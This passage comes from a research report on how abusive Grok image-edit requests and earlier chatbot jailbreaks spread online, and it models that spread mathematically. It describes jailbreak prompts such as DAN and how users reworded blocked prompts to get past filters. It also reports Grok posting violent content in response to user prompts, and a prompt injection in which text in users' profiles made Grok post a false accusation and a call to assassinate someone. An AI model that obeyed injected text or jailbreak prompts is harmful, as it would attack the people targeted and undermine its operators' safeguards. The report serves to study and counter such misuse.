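The true share from repeat requesters is probably higher than 56.2%. If the sample included about one reply in six, someone who made three abusive requests during the five weeks would usually appear once or not at all. People can also spread their requests across several accounts. The Centre for Information Resilience examined an hour of requests and found that six of the 20 most active accounts had joined X in 2025. It suspected that some people were opening new accounts to avoid being held responsible, although most of the 20 were older.

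General use of Grok looks less concentrated than abusive use. In the spring 2025 sample, the most active 1% of users made 8.56% of all calls, whereas in the 2026 sample the top 1% of abusive requesters made 20.3% of the abusive calls. Some of the difference may come from sampling, because the 2025 sample probably captured a smaller share of calls and so missed more repeat use.

The same problem affects another finding by Bobek and colleagues, that 76.8% of users appeared only once in the sample. Some of them may have called Grok at other times. Mei and colleagues counted 7.1 million calls in the last week of August 2025, so if use was anywhere near that level in the spring, a sample of 169,137 calls over nearly three months would miss most of any one person's calls. But frequent callers are also more likely to get into a sample, so the true share of one-time users could be higher or lower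 than 76.8%.

Copying can explain only part of the abuse in early 2026, because many cases came from repeat users. The 1,526 cases came from 839 users, so at most 839 can have been adoptions, meaning a user's first such request. The other 687, or 45%, came from users who had already made one during the study. Many of the 839 users had probably made their first request before 19 February, perhaps during the January wave. Stopping all new copying would not have removed these users.

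Fontana and colleagues conclude that restricting repeat requesters could reduce the problem but not end it, which is one argument for capping calls per user. Such restrictions might also reduce copying, because a user who makes 30 abusive edits under 30 different posts shows the prompt to 30 audiences and may recruit more imitators than a user who tries it once.

The January wave may have looked different, because when a practice grows very quickly, many of the people doing it are new. Users in Bouchaud's collection averaged only 2.4 images each, including harmless ones. This sample was also partial, so it can't show how much of the rise came from new users.

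### How could a prompt reach so many people?

Abusive requests to Grok became common within days, even though a typical Grok reply in these samples gets only a few dozen views. Abusive images may have been seen by more people than typical replies. Most calls in the samples were questions, fact-checks and arguments, and none of the four studies reports how many views the abusive images had.

Images with small audiences can still draw many views in total. If 200,000 sexualised images a day had 147 views each, the average from the autumn sample, they would have drawn 29 million views a day. That could help explain how the wave continued once it was large. It explains the start less well, because the hundreds of requests that The Quint found by 30 December would have drawn only tens of thousands of views in total. Some requests, or the news of them, probably reached much larger audiences. The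 best-supported explanations are broadcasts by very large accounts and calls to Grok under popular posts, but there are others, and they would leave different traces in the data.

Users often called Grok under posts that were already popular. In the spring 2025 sample, the posts they asked about averaged about 1.2 million impressions. A few extremely popular posts raise that average, but the median post at the top of a thread in the autumn sample still had 39,304 views. If even a small fraction of readers open the replies, thousands of people may see a request. Joke requests also came much earlier than others in the spring sample. The median joke request came about 16 minutes after the post, compared with six hours for requests to verify something. If abusive edits follow the same pattern as jokes, they appear while the post is still gaining readers. Researchers could check this by recording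 the views of each abusive reply and the age and popularity of the post above it. To show that readers then copied the request, they would need X's own records of who saw it.

Quote posts could spread a request further, because a user who quotes one of Grok's answers, whether to laugh at it or condemn it, shows it to their own followers. Migliarini and colleagues found Grok slightly ahead of human users only in quotes, with an average of 0.68 per reply against 0.55. The margins of error overlap a little, and most of those quotes had nothing to do with abuse. A better test would collect every quote of an abusive image, with its views, and check whether the quoting users' followers began making similar requests sooner than comparable users did.

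X's recommender system may also have shown some calls to people who followed neither the caller nor the target. A public view count combines views from recommendations, searches and people reading the thread. X could separate these using its internal records. Outside researchers could get a partial answer by setting up test accounts or asking volunteers to share what appears in their feeds.

Some users may never have seen the prompt on X, because others were sharing prompts on Reddit and Telegram. According to The Quint, users of Reddit's Grok forum also discussed how to reword prompts once Grok began blocking them. Screenshots can spread there too. In X's records, a person who learned a prompt on Reddit would look like someone who had thought of it alone. To detect this, researchers could compare when distinctive wordings first appeared on X and elsewhere.

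Prompts can also spread through broadcasts by news outlets or accounts with huge followings. Musk made his bikini request in public and replied "Perfect" to the result, as PetaPixel shows, so his followers could see the request, the picture and his approval together. An earlier episode suggests that a single post can greatly increase use. On 27 August 2025, Grok's account posted a marketing video that drew more than 78 million views, and calls rose sharply until about 1 September. Mei and colleagues suggest that the video caused the rise but say they can't be certain.

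Hourly counts of first-time requesters would help test this explanation. If a broadcast brought them in, their number should jump soon after the post or article appeared, including among users with no connection to earlier requesters. The wording of their requests would also help, because people who learned about the practice from the news should word their first requests in more varied ways than people who saw a working example on X.

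## How earlier exploits spread through prompt-sharing communities and public bots

People copied misuse prompts from one another long before the Grok wave. Soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, users began trading "jailbreaks", prompts that get a chatbot to ignore its safeguards. Copying is easier to trace with jailbreaks than with requests to Grok, because many jailbreaks run to hundreds of words, and two strangers are very unlikely to write the same long text independently.

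### Tracing jailbreaks in 2023

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, gathered 15,140 prompts that users had shared between December 2022 and December 2023. Their 14 sources included three Reddit forums, six Discord servers (chat groups that people join by invitation) and three prompt-sharing websites. They identified 1,405 of the prompts as jailbreaks, mainly from users' own labels.

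They then sorted the jailbreaks into groups. For every pair, they calculated the Levenshtein distance, the number of characters one has to add, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. They converted this into a similarity score, linked every pair that scored above 0.5, and used an algorithm to find clusters of heavily linked prompts. This gave 131 groups, each roughly one original prompt and its variants.

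The method can miss jailbreaks that reuse an idea in new wording. If a user read a jailbreak and wrote a new one on the same principle, the two prompts could easily end up in different groups. The method would also work badly on Grok requests, which are usually too short for similar wording to prove copying.

Most groups hardly spread. About nine in ten had fewer than nine prompts, and these lasted 42 days on average and involved two accounts and two sources, compared with 208 days, 24 accounts and seven sources for the larger groups. Shen and colleagues think that users pass on and modify the prompts that work, while the rest soon vanish. That seems right, but group size itself explains some of the difference, since a group with more prompts has more chances to turn up in another place or on a later date.

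Even the larger groups grew slowly by the standards of X. Twenty-four accounts in 208 days is about one new account every nine days, whereas Bouchaud's sample of Grok images from eight days in the winter of 2025 came from 8,500 users. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Shen and colleagues counted accounts that posted a jailbreak for others to use, while Bouchaud counted people who used Grok in public, where using a prompt also means posting it. Of the 803 accounts Shen and colleagues counted, 79% posted a jailbreak only once, and far more people presumably pasted one into ChatGPT without sharing it.

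### How long prompts took to move

The earliest of the large groups of prompts grew from one that told ChatGPT to play DAN, a character without rules. Shen and colleagues first saw it on a Reddit forum on 8 January 2023, and its variants began appearing on other Reddit forums and on Discord about a month later. Groups usually reached websites last, an average of 23 days after they first appeared on Reddit or Discord.

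The 23-day average measures the time until somebody uploaded the prompt to a website, but people could learn it much sooner, since anyone who read DAN on Reddit could use it immediately. The average also describes a period that soon ended. From September 2023, websites supplied about three quarters or more of the jailbreaks in the collection, and two of the newest large groups appeared only on the website FlowGPT.

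Fortune (2023) described one of these sites, where visitors could add jailbreaks, try other people's and vote on how well they worked, so a newcomer could pick from a ranking instead of following a forum. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) used votes of this kind to simulate demand. In the simulation, novices chose the prompts with the most votes and experienced users chose those gaining votes fastest, but these rules were assumptions, not based on observations of real users.

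One group of prompts spread much more slowly than the rest. Shen and colleagues call it "Anarchy" because its prompts tend to draw out unethical answers. It took 109 days to get from Discord to websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. The researchers found Discord comments in which users explicitly asked each other not to post the prompts on public platforms, to avoid detection.

This is good evidence that secrecy can slow a prompt's spread, but it doesn't show that secrecy kept the Anarchy prompts working. The last one in the collection appeared 159 days after the first, a shorter run than the 208-day average for larger groups, and only 17 days after the group reached Reddit. OpenAI may have blocked the prompts once they were public, or users may have taken them back to private channels the researchers couldn't see.

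A blocked prompt can sometimes work again after small changes to its wording. After OpenAI updated ChatGPT in November 2023, about 71% of the jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues tested worked less than 10% of the time. But when the researchers changed 10% of the words in the most effective ones, the success rate rose from 48% to 86%. Such edits need no technical skill. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) found that prompts from specialist jailbreak communities barely differed in complexity from those on general platforms. Members of those communities seem to have an advantage mainly in knowing what currently works.

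### What happens when a forum closes

The Reddit forum devoted to jailbreaking ChatGPT had 13,500 members when Shen and colleagues studied it. It had more than 200,000 followers by the time Reddit banned it in December 2025, according to WIRED's *Google’s and OpenAI’s Chatbots Can Strip Women in Photos Down to Bikinis*. Its users had also begun making fake images. In one exchange WIRED found, a user posted a photo of a woman in a sari and asked for someone to put her in a bikini, and another user replied with the altered photo. PiunikaWeb (2025) relayed a complaint that Reddit had banned the community without warning.

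Nobody has tracked where those followers went, but an earlier closure gives some idea. MrDeepfakes, a forum for fake sexual images, shut down on 5 May 2025. A week before, the US House of Representatives had passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) examined what happened next on the anonymous message board 4chan and on two other sites they chose not to name.

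The researchers used a method called synthetic control. For each section devoted to fake images, they combined other pornographic sections of the same site, weighted so that their joint activity matched the fake-image section's before the vote. The estimated effect is the gap between the two after the vote. The fake-image section of the first site had about 737 more posts a week than its comparison, the AI section of the second had about 103 more, and 4chan's request board had about 3,294 more. New contributors also increased on the two sites where the researchers could count them. The second site's sections for celebrities and for "fakes" in general showed no significant change.

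Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the law and the closure moved activity elsewhere without reducing it. Some of their results have other possible explanations. On the first site, the gap began to open in March, before the vote. 4chan was offline from 14 to 25 April, which makes its trend harder to interpret. Image generators were also improving throughout, which would raise activity in the fake-image sections much more than in the comparison sections. The evidence that the two events caused the increases is therefore fairly weak, but the results do count against a large, lasting fall in activity on these sites. MrDeepfakes itself had opened a week after Reddit banned an earlier deepfake forum in 2018.

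### Who teaches newcomers

People on these forums mostly use open models, which anyone can download and run without a company's filters. A newcomer therefore has to learn a procedure, whereas a Grok user only has to write a sentence.

*It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) examines 282,154 posts from a long-running series of 4chan threads between June and November 2025. About 1.3% of the posts came from "educators", people who share tools and guides or answer technical questions. The researchers could follow only the 391 people who posted under a name. Of these, 172 posted generated images, and 71 of the 172 had first appeared in another role, usually just chatting. Forty of the 71 had interacted with an educator before posting their first image.

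That is 56%, and Medeiros and colleagues suggest that disrupting educators might work better than targeting images alone. But they give no matching figure for named users who never posted an image. People who post a lot will encounter educators more often whatever they do later, so the true effect of teaching could be much smaller. More than 95% of posts were anonymous, and people who choose a name may be unusually keen to take part.

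Newcomers had a strong reason to learn to make images themselves, because asking rarely worked. Medeiros and colleagues found that only 3.7% of requests for images or tools got a reply that supplied them. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, found a rate of 22.6% on a different 4chan board in early 2026. Part of the gap comes from how they counted, since Medeiros and colleagues looked for a direct reply, whereas Cui and colleagues usually searched the whole thread for a fake image with the same face. By either count, most requests failed, and people who did get a picture still didn't know how to make one.

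Cui and colleagues identified 61 named providers who had each posted at least five fake images during the 41 days they studied. Together they posted about a fifth of all the fakes on the board, and one posted 780. Seventeen of the 61 also gave practical advice, such as which hardware to buy or how to word a prompt.

Requests peaked when the most active provider opened new threads. The researchers take this as evidence that a visible, responsive provider creates demand. That may be true, but such threads will also collect requests that people would otherwise have posted elsewhere or held back until a provider appeared. If the effect is real, it matters for X, where Grok could answer at any hour and usually did so within minutes.

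Some of these forum users, who had experience of making fakes, were already discussing Grok in the months before December 2025. Medeiros and colleagues counted 1,295 mentions of it in the 4chan threads, about 13% of all mentions of AI models. Nobody has shown that any of these users helped start the winter wave on X.

Reddit users had a financial reason to recruit others to commercial "nudify" apps, because referral links can earn the poster free credits when a new customer pays. Medeiros and colleagues found 1,543 users who mentioned such an app, and two thirds of them also posted a referral link. The ten most prolific posters wrote about 34 posts each but received only 21 replies in total. Many users instead put their links in replies to posts that were already getting attention, and one post collected about 380 such replies.

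In October 2025, the most-mentioned app changed its terms so that it could end rewards and remove credits. Mentions of it then fell sharply, and many of the rest were complaints about lost credits. This is only one app, and some of its users moved to competitors, but the drop suggests that much of the promotion depended on the reward. X's payments to popular subscribers could similarly encourage people to share misuse prompts, although X pays for attention rather than recruits.

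### Exploits of public bots

When a chatbot posts publicly, users can exploit it in front of an audience, and news reports are often the only record of what happened. Two episodes before and after the image wave also involved Grok.

On 4 July 2025, Musk announced that Grok had improved significantly. By the following Tuesday, it was calling itself "MechaHitler" (Michigan Public, *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'*, 2025). The same week, Grok responded to user prompts about Will Stancil, a Minnesota political analyst, with violent rape fantasies and instructions for picking his front door lock, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Minnesota political analyst Will Stancil faces disturbing threats from X chatbot Grok* (2025).

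These prompts may have spread by copying, but an update changes a model for everyone at once, so many users could have discovered the new behaviour on their own. The posts might have helped show which happened, but many of Grok's later disappeared. The image wave raises the same problem, since it also began around the time Grok was changed.

In the second episode, users found that they could get Grok to repeat text they put in their X profiles. They used this to make Grok's account post a baseless accusation of a sex crime against Musk and a call to assassinate him. The posts appeared on 11 August 2026 and users shared them widely, according to an IBTimes UK report of 15 August. By 14 August, InternetUA, a Ukrainian news site, had picked up the story from the American site Futurism.

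When users asked Grok for an explanation, it attributed its behaviour to a prompt injection, meaning it had treated text it was reading as an instruction. A chatbot's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence, but this one fits what the users had done.

An onlooker could learn less from these posts than from an edited photo. The words that triggered Grok's reply were in the caller's profile, so somebody who saw only the reply might have thought it was spontaneous. They would have needed to check the profile or read an explanation elsewhere to repeat the trick. News reports explained it, and more people may have learned the technique from them than from the posts. There is no known count of how many users tried it, and no record of who copied whom.

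### Guarded craft and open imitation

Some people in these cases wanted to keep a technique among themselves, a pattern that can be called *guarded craft*, while others wanted as many people as possible to see the result. Each additional user of a jailbreak makes the company more likely to notice and block it. The Discord users who asked for secrecy evidently reasoned this way, as did the Telegram user who complained that public requests would ruin Grok for everyone.

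People also move to private channels to avoid punishment. Medeiros and colleagues found that veteran members wrote 8% of the 4chan posts but 34% of those mentioning Session, an encrypted messaging app. One user preferred Session groups because sharing there "isn't technically covered in the law". But the same community reposted links to its guides whenever a new thread began. Its members hid the most extreme images but shared the instructions openly, the opposite of what someone protecting a technique would do.

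The chance to earn money can also either encourage or discourage sharing. Some of the providers that Cui and colleagues studied seemed to post free pictures on 4chan to advertise paid work on Discord or Telegram. Providers who sell pictures have a reason not to teach customers how to make their own, yet 17 of the 61 active providers shared advice, perhaps because they cared more about reputation than lost sales.

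In *open imitation*, the reward is publicity. A user who gets Grok to insult its owner gains nothing if nobody sees it, and loses little if the exploit is blocked the following week, because people have already seen the joke. Such exploits can spread quickly, since everyone who takes part also advertises them. The Quint describes the image wave this way, saying that curiosity turned into imitation as screenshots of successful edits circulated, but it offers no measurements to support this.

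Workarounds are hard to keep secret when the model is called in public. Somebody who learns one in a private Telegram group reveals it the first time they use it under a stranger's post on X, unless they can hide part of the method, as with the profile text. After that, an agreement among the other members to keep it secret does little. Private groups could still matter as places where users develop new workarounds after a block.

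The famous cases can't show how likely a new exploit is to spread or which features help, such as being simple, funny or aimed at someone well known, because reporters write about the exploits that caught on and not the ones that failed. If users tried 500 tricks on Grok in the summer of 2026 and one caught on, the news would cover that one, but the 499 failures might have been just as simple and funny.

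The jailbreak collection is better in this respect because it includes failures, and most of its groups stayed small. Even so, it contains only prompts that somebody posted where the researchers could search. A prompt that five friends kept to themselves would appear in neither the collection nor the news. People therefore probably keep prompts secret more often than it seems, because the known examples are only the ones that leaked.

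## Models of spread and the network features that speed adoption

Mathematical models can show what it would take for a misuse prompt to spread, even though the known exploits can't show which prompts will catch on. Nobody designed these models for publicly callable AI, and most of the numbers below are illustrations, not estimates. The models are still useful because a measure that would end a cascade under one may do little under another.

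### Counting viewers

In the simplest model, every adopter makes one call, and every viewer has the same chance of copying it. The reproduction number is then:

R = new viewers per call × chance that a viewer adopts

The median Grok reply in the spring 2025 sample had 44 impressions. If 44 new people saw each call, a misuse prompt would spread only when more than one in 44 of them, or about 2.3%, went on to use it. The real threshold would be higher, because impressions include repeat views, and Bobek and colleagues suspect that the main reader of a typical reply is the person who asked for it.

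But growth depends on how many adopters all the calls produce together, so what matters is the mean audience rather than the median. Suppose 99 replies in 100 have 44 views and the other has 100,000. The median is still 44, but the mean is about 1,044, and the chance of adoption per view needed for growth falls below 0.1%. Real audiences may be less lopsided. The autumn 2025 sample had a mean of 147 views, at which growth would require a chance of about 0.7%.

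Even a measured mean can be unreliable if the sample misses one widely viewed reply. Migliarini and colleagues describe engagement on X as following a power law, in which a few threads attract a very large share of the total. Adding one reply with 10 million views to a sample of 10,000 replies raises the mean by about 1,000 views.

Lopsided audiences also make the start of a cascade depend largely on luck. In the example above, an adoption chance of 0.19% gives an R of 2, so the number of adopters should double every round. Yet about 91% of adopters would recruit nobody, and a cascade started by one user would die out about 99 times in 100. If every call instead had 1,044 viewers, R would be the same, but only about one cascade in five would die out. A prompt could therefore fail to spread dozens of times and still be capable of rapid growth, because nobody had yet used it in front of 100,000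 people.

Repeat use also raises R. If a user calls the model 30 times and each call reaches 44 new viewers, 1,320 people see the prompt, so its use would grow if only about 0.08% of them adopted it.

### What halving the exposures does

When R is below 1, one starter produces R adopters on average, they produce R² more, and so on. The expected size of the cascade, including the starter, is 1/(1 − R). *Branching process descriptions of information cascades on Twitter* (2020) explains that researchers have used this result, from the Galton-Watson theory of family trees, to predict how many posts a single tweet will set off.

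If R is 0.5, the average cascade has two adopters, including the first. At 0.8 it has five, and at 0.9 it has ten. Lowering R is worthwhile even when it is already below 1, since going from 0.9 to 0.8 halves the average number of adopters.

Suppose a platform halves the number of people who see each call, and nothing else changes. If R was 1.5, it falls to 0.75. A hundred adopters would have led to 150 in the next round and 225 in the one after, but now they lead to 75 and then 56, and the cascade ends with about 400 adopters in total. If R was 3, it falls to 1.5, and the prompt keeps spreading. To end a cascade, the platform has to remove more than 1 − 1/R of the exposures, which is a third when R is 1.5 and two thirds when R is 3.

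Halving the exposures would still slow the spread in the second case. Going from 100 new adopters a round to 10,000 takes just over four rounds when R is 3 and more than eleven when R is 1.5. The length of the delay depends on how long a round lasts, which R does not measure. A platform has far less time to react when copying takes ten minutes than when it takes a day, even if R is identical.

### When one example is not enough

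A viewer may need to see more than one example of a misuse prompt before copying it. In *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties* (2007), Centola and Macy argued that people often take up costly, risky or controversial behaviour only after several others have. They gave four reasons: some behaviour is more valuable when more people take part, several sources make a claim more credible, several participants make an action seem more legitimate, and emotions build up in crowds.

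Credibility is probably the least important of these for misuse prompts, since one successful call is enough to show that a prompt works. Legitimacy and numbers could matter more, because joining a crowd may feel less deviant and less risky than being the first.

In their model, people are arranged in a ring, and each has ties to the two nearest people on each side. Everyone adopts a behaviour once two of their contacts have adopted it. If two neighbours start, the next person along has ties to both and adopts. The person after that then has two contacts who have adopted, and the behaviour spreads round the ring.

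A disease would spread across a single tie between an adopter and a stranger on the far side of the network, but a behaviour that requires two adopting contacts would not, because the stranger sees only one adopter. The behaviour needs a bridge of three ties. Two connect adopters to the first person on the far side, who then adopts. The third connects an adopter to that person's neighbour, who now sees one distant adopter and one local one. If people need three adopting contacts, the bridge must have six ties, and a threshold of *a* contacts requires a(a + 1)/2 ties.

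Long-distance ties can hinder spread if they replace local ones, because they break up the local bridges. Centola and Macy simulated a grid of 40,000 people with eight contacts each. When people adopted a behaviour only after two of their contacts had, it stopped spreading once roughly 10% of the ties were random, or about 3% when they needed three.

This result depends heavily on the rule that nobody adopts after seeing only one adopter. *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (Eckles, Mossel and colleagues, 2018) relaxes that rule slightly by giving people with one adopting contact a small chance of adopting. The behaviour can then spread past gaps in the local chain until a distant person has long ties to enough adopters. In a simulated network of 1,000 people, the behaviour spread faster in the version with more long ties when that chance was above 0.74%. Adding random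 ties also sped up spread in the paper's simulations on hundreds of real social networks.

Centola and Macy had tried a rule with some randomness and still found that long ties slowed spread, but their version also let people give up the behaviour. Eckles and colleagues' assumption fits misuse prompts better, because some users surely copy a request after seeing it once, and someone who has learned a prompt doesn't unlearn it, though they may stop using it. The important quantity is therefore how much a second or third example raises the chance of copying.

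### Reinforcement by degrees

Keating, Gleeson and O'Sullivan (2022), in *A multi-type branching process method for modelling complex contagion on clustered networks*, let the chance rise with every contact who adopts. In their model, a person who has not adopted before does so at the *k*th exposure with this probability:

1 − (1 − p)(1 − α)^(k − 1)

The chance of adoption at the first exposure is p, and α sets the strength of reinforcement. If p is 1% and α is 5%, the chance rises from 1% at the first exposure to about 6% at the second and about 11% at the third. If α is zero, the chance is the same at every exposure, which is simple contagion.

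The simple calculation of R doesn't work here, because it traces each recruit to one recruiter and ignores any other adopters that person saw. Keating and colleagues instead track small groups of friends. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla all know each other, and Ana adopts. If Ben then copies her, Carla has seen two adopters, so the group is in a different state. Keating's team calculates how many groups in each state one group produces, on average, in the next round. These averages form a matrix whose largest eigenvalue is the factor by which the number of groups eventually multiplies each round, and the tipping point is 1, as with R.

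They applied this method to networks in which everyone has six contacts. If none of a person's contacts know each other, the behaviour grows when p is above 20%, because each new adopter has five contacts left to recruit. If the contacts form three pairs of friends and there is no reinforcement, p must be above about 21%, because some exposures reach people whom a mutual friend has already recruited.

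Reinforcement can reverse this. Solving their equations shows that when the first exposure works 20% of the time, the clustered network does better once the second works more than about 31% of the time. But even if the second exposure always worked, the first would still have to work more than 13% of the time. Clusters lower the requirement but don't remove it, because somebody has to copy the first adopter before anyone can see two. These percentages are high because each person has only six contacts, and a call with thousands of viewers could spread at far lower ones.

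### Reach against reinforcement

A network tie can extend a behaviour's reach to someone new or reinforce it for someone who has already seen it. *Diffusion of complex contagions is shaped by a trade-off* (Wan, Riedl and Lazer, 2024) compares these effects using a model in which people adopt at a base rate until they have seen a set number of different adopters, and at a higher rate from then on.

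For example, suppose that everyone has six contacts and three connected people have adopted. Each of the first two adopters a person sees gives a 20% chance of adoption, and a higher rate applies from the third on. In a random network, the three adopters have 14 other contacts between them, each of whom sees one adopter, which yields 2.8 new adopters on average. In a tightly clustered ring, the three reach only six people, of whom two see all three adopters, two see two, and two see one. If the higher rate is 80%, the ring yields about 2.9 new adopters, nearly the same as the random network. If it is 40%, the ring yields only about 2.4, so the random network's wider reach produces more adoption.

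Wan and colleagues found that, over many rounds, some behaviours spread farther in clustered networks and some in random ones. Others reached most people in both, but more quickly in random networks, and the rest hardly spread in either. Even under the conditions that suited them best, clustered networks had an advantage of at least five percentage points in no more than 22% of the combinations of rates tested. The higher rate had to be nearly twice the base rate, which Wan and colleagues say real studies rarely find.

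The 22% figure is the share of a grid of possible rates in which behaviours spread better in clusters. It may not match the share of real behaviours that do, since those may bunch together in one part of the grid. If almost nobody uses a misuse prompt after one example but many do after three, it belongs in the part where clusters help it spread. Wan and colleagues also gave everyone the same number of contacts, which is very unlike X.

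Their model also shows why it matters how long a call stays visible. In a random network where everyone has ten contacts, a behaviour spreads widely if the base rate is above 11% and adopters influence others for one round. If they remain influential for five rounds, the threshold drops to 2.3%, because each contact has five chances to copy them. Deleting calls quickly should therefore slow copying, if X removes them before they get most of their views.

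### Broadcasts and chains

Goel, Anderson and colleagues (2016), in *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion*, devised a measure called structural virality to tell broadcasts from chains of copying. It is the average number of links between two adopters in a tree that links each adopter to the person they copied.

If everyone copies the same source, any two copiers are two links apart, so the average distance between adopters is close to 2 whether there are 100 adopters or a million. If each person copies only the previous adopter, the average for 1,000 adopters is about 334. Real cascades fall between these extremes.

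Goel and colleagues measured around a billion cascades of links to news stories, videos, pictures and petitions on Twitter in 2011 and 2012. The average cascade had 1.3 posters, and only about one in 4,000 reached 100. Large cascades took many shapes, and size was only weakly related to shape. Even among picture and video cascades with at least 10,000 posters, median structural virality was below 3, so these had grown mostly through large broadcasts. Petitions scored between 7 and 8, perhaps because few celebrities share them.

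This suggests that pictures that "go viral" usually spread mostly through large accounts. But these cascades were made up of people reposting a link, which is closer to sharing Grok's output than to adopting a prompt. The researchers also assumed that people had found a link through an account they followed. On today's X, this method would misclassify many copiers as independent starters, because the recommender system shows users posts from accounts they don't follow.

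Goel and colleagues then simulated cascades in a network of 25 million people, a few of whom had enormous followings. The simulation that best matched the Twitter data had an R of about 0.5, well below 1. Large cascades still occurred because a chain that was dying out occasionally reached someone with a huge audience.

Their R is the adoption chance multiplied by the average number of contacts per person. This understates the potential for growth in a network with large hubs, because well-connected people are more likely to come across a behaviour and also pass it on to more people. Under the standard formula, the tipping point for R is 1/(1 + (s/m)²), where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the number of contacts. If s is three times m, the tipping point is 0.1 instead of 1. The effect may be weaker on X, where someone with 10 million followers may follow only a few accounts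 and so see few prompts.

### Adding an outside source

The models so far leave out people who learn of a prompt from the news. *Complex Contagions* (Guilbeault, Becker and Centola, 2018), a review of the field, describes research on how Twitter grew. Media coverage measurably increased the number of people who joined, but influence between users accounted for most of the growth. The review also cites evidence that advertising campaigns resemble simple contagion in the initial broadcast and complex contagion once people start to pass them on.

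News coverage and copying can produce identical growth curves, which is one reason the daily image counts from X are weak evidence of which one drove the spread. Suppose news of an exploit reaches 100,000 new readers on Monday, 200,000 on Tuesday, 400,000 on Wednesday and 800,000 on Thursday, and 1% of them try it. The number of new adopters doubles each day, from 1,000 to 8,000. If coverage then fades, the running total flattens into an S-shape, just as it would if users had been copying each other and had run out of new people to recruit. Goel and colleagues plotted a sample of Twitter cascades, and the curve of the one closest to a pure broadcast was almost indistinguishable from that of the most chain-like one.

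Dividing each day's new adopters by the previous day's would give an R of 2. But in the news example no one copied anyone, so the true R is zero. Hiding public calls would therefore not change the number of new adopters, though it could end a real cascade growing at the same rate.

When an outside source brings in adopters and other people copy them, the effects multiply. If a news story brings in 10,000 initial adopters and each adopter is copied by an average of 0.8 others (R = 0.8), the total is 50,000 adopters. If X lowers R to 0.4, the total is about 16,700. Reducing copying can prevent most of the abuse even when an outside source started it and R was never above 1.

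### What this implies for particular network features

The models agree on some features of a network and disagree on others, as the table shows.

| Feature | If one example is enough | If people need several examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Account with a huge following | Adoptions rise in proportion to views | Many people get a first example, but all from the same source |
| Tight cluster of users | Wastes exposures on people who have already seen the prompt | Helps if reinforcement is strong |
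| Bridge between communities | One tie is enough | Several overlapping ties are usually necessary |
| Recommendation to non-followers | Raises R by adding new viewers | Helps most if one user sees several callers |
| Trending list | Acts as a broadcast | Can supply reach and reinforcement together |

Centola and Macy modeled hubs by giving one person in eight enough influence to convert any contact alone, and this did not help complex contagions cross the network. But they kept average influence constant by making everyone else less persuasive, so it took more local adopters to recruit the next person. That seems unrealistic for X, where a celebrity's influence doesn't make ordinary users less influential.

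They also point out that a hub may be slow to adopt because it sees so many people who haven't. Even so, a hub's example can make its audience more likely to adopt when they see another. If a million people see one celebrity make a request, the next example each of them sees will be their second. At the rates used above to illustrate Keating and colleagues' formula, their chance of adopting at that point would be 6% instead of 1%.

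If people adopt a prompt only after seeing several others use it, the prompt could stay within a tight cluster that has few ties to other groups. Members who constantly see each other's calls may adopt it quickly, but one member's link to a different community isn't enough to carry it there. Friends and neighbours have traditionally formed the widest bridges (those with the most ties between groups), but *Complex contagions* (2022) notes that wide bridges can also form online between people who live far apart. For example, two forums that share hundreds of members would have a wide bridge between them.

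Recommending a user's posts beyond their followers works like adding many random long ties. Under the simple model and Eckles and colleagues' version of the threshold model, this should speed up adoption. Under a strict threshold, it would do so only if the same person saw several callers. A recommender system could cause this by itself. If a user lingers on one edited photo and X responds by showing five more from different callers, the user gets the reinforcement that a cluster of friends would otherwise provide.

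A trending list can speed adoption further, because someone who opens a trending topic may see dozens of callers at once. It can also create a tipping point. Suppose R is 0.9 while a topic is unlisted and 1.3 once the list brings in extra viewers. The prompt would normally die out, but if a chance burst of calls gets the topic onto the list, its use starts to grow. Keeping abusive topics off the list would hold R at 0.9 without blocking any calls.

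### Blocking one wording

So far, R has described a single prompt, but users change prompts as they copy them. Each variant has its own R, and blocking one wording lowers R only for that wording.

Suppose that 1,000 people a day use a common wording, and ten use a variant with an R of 1.2. Fully blocking the common wording reduces abuse by 99% overnight, but the variant continues to spread, and after about 25 rounds it has 1,000 new users a round. If one in ten blocked users switches to the variant, it reaches that level in about 12 rounds.

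The variant could grow faster than before, because it no longer competes with the common wording for the same potential users. But a visible refusal may convince some onlookers that the whole practice has stopped working, which would lower R for every variant. To end the spread, a platform has to bring R below 1 for each variant, including any that users develop in response to the block. A filter that checks the resulting picture could do this more easily than one that checks for particular words.

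### The target's audience

In most of these models of spread, a behaviour passes from adopters to their own contacts. When someone calls an AI model in a reply to a target's post, much of the audience may come from the target's post instead. Suppose a caller with 100 followers tags Grok under a post with a million views. If 20 followers see the call, and 1% of the post's viewers open the replies and see it, then 10,000 of the 10,020 people who see the call come from the target's audience.

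A caller's own position in the network hardly matters when anybody can use a prompt underneath a famous person's posts. The famous person doesn't have to adopt the prompt to spread it. The well-connected people Centola and Macy describe are slow to adopt, but that doesn't stop a prompt from spreading if callers can reach their audiences without persuading them.

Public threads also weaken the trade-off between reach and reinforcement. In a network of friends, people who see several adopters usually belong to a cluster, and clusters limit reach. But if five strangers make similar requests under one popular photo, thousands of unconnected readers see all five within seconds. Strangers may be less persuasive than friends. In one of Centola and Macy's tests, two acquaintances had as much influence as one close friend, but even at that rate, five strangers in a thread would have more influence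 than two friends.

Calls in the same thread share an audience, so five calls with 10,000 views each may reach 10,000 people rather than 50,000. R also falls over time, as more of the people willing to use a prompt have already used it.

The chance of adoption surely also varies between viewers, so a prompt can keep spreading within one group even when the average chance is low. Suppose that one viewer in 10,000 adopts a prompt in the general public, but one in 20 does in a community that enjoys harassing women. A call seen only by 40 members of that community has an R of 2, compared with 0.1 for a call seen only by 1,000 members of the public.

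## Experiments and exposure data on when people copy others online

If one example is enough to make someone copy a misuse prompt, a platform has to reduce the total number of people who see it. If people need examples from several users, it may be enough to keep the same people from seeing many of these requests. No known experiment has tested which is true of misuse prompts. Researchers have run such tests with health forums, hashtags, songs and rude comments, which only partly resemble misuse prompts.

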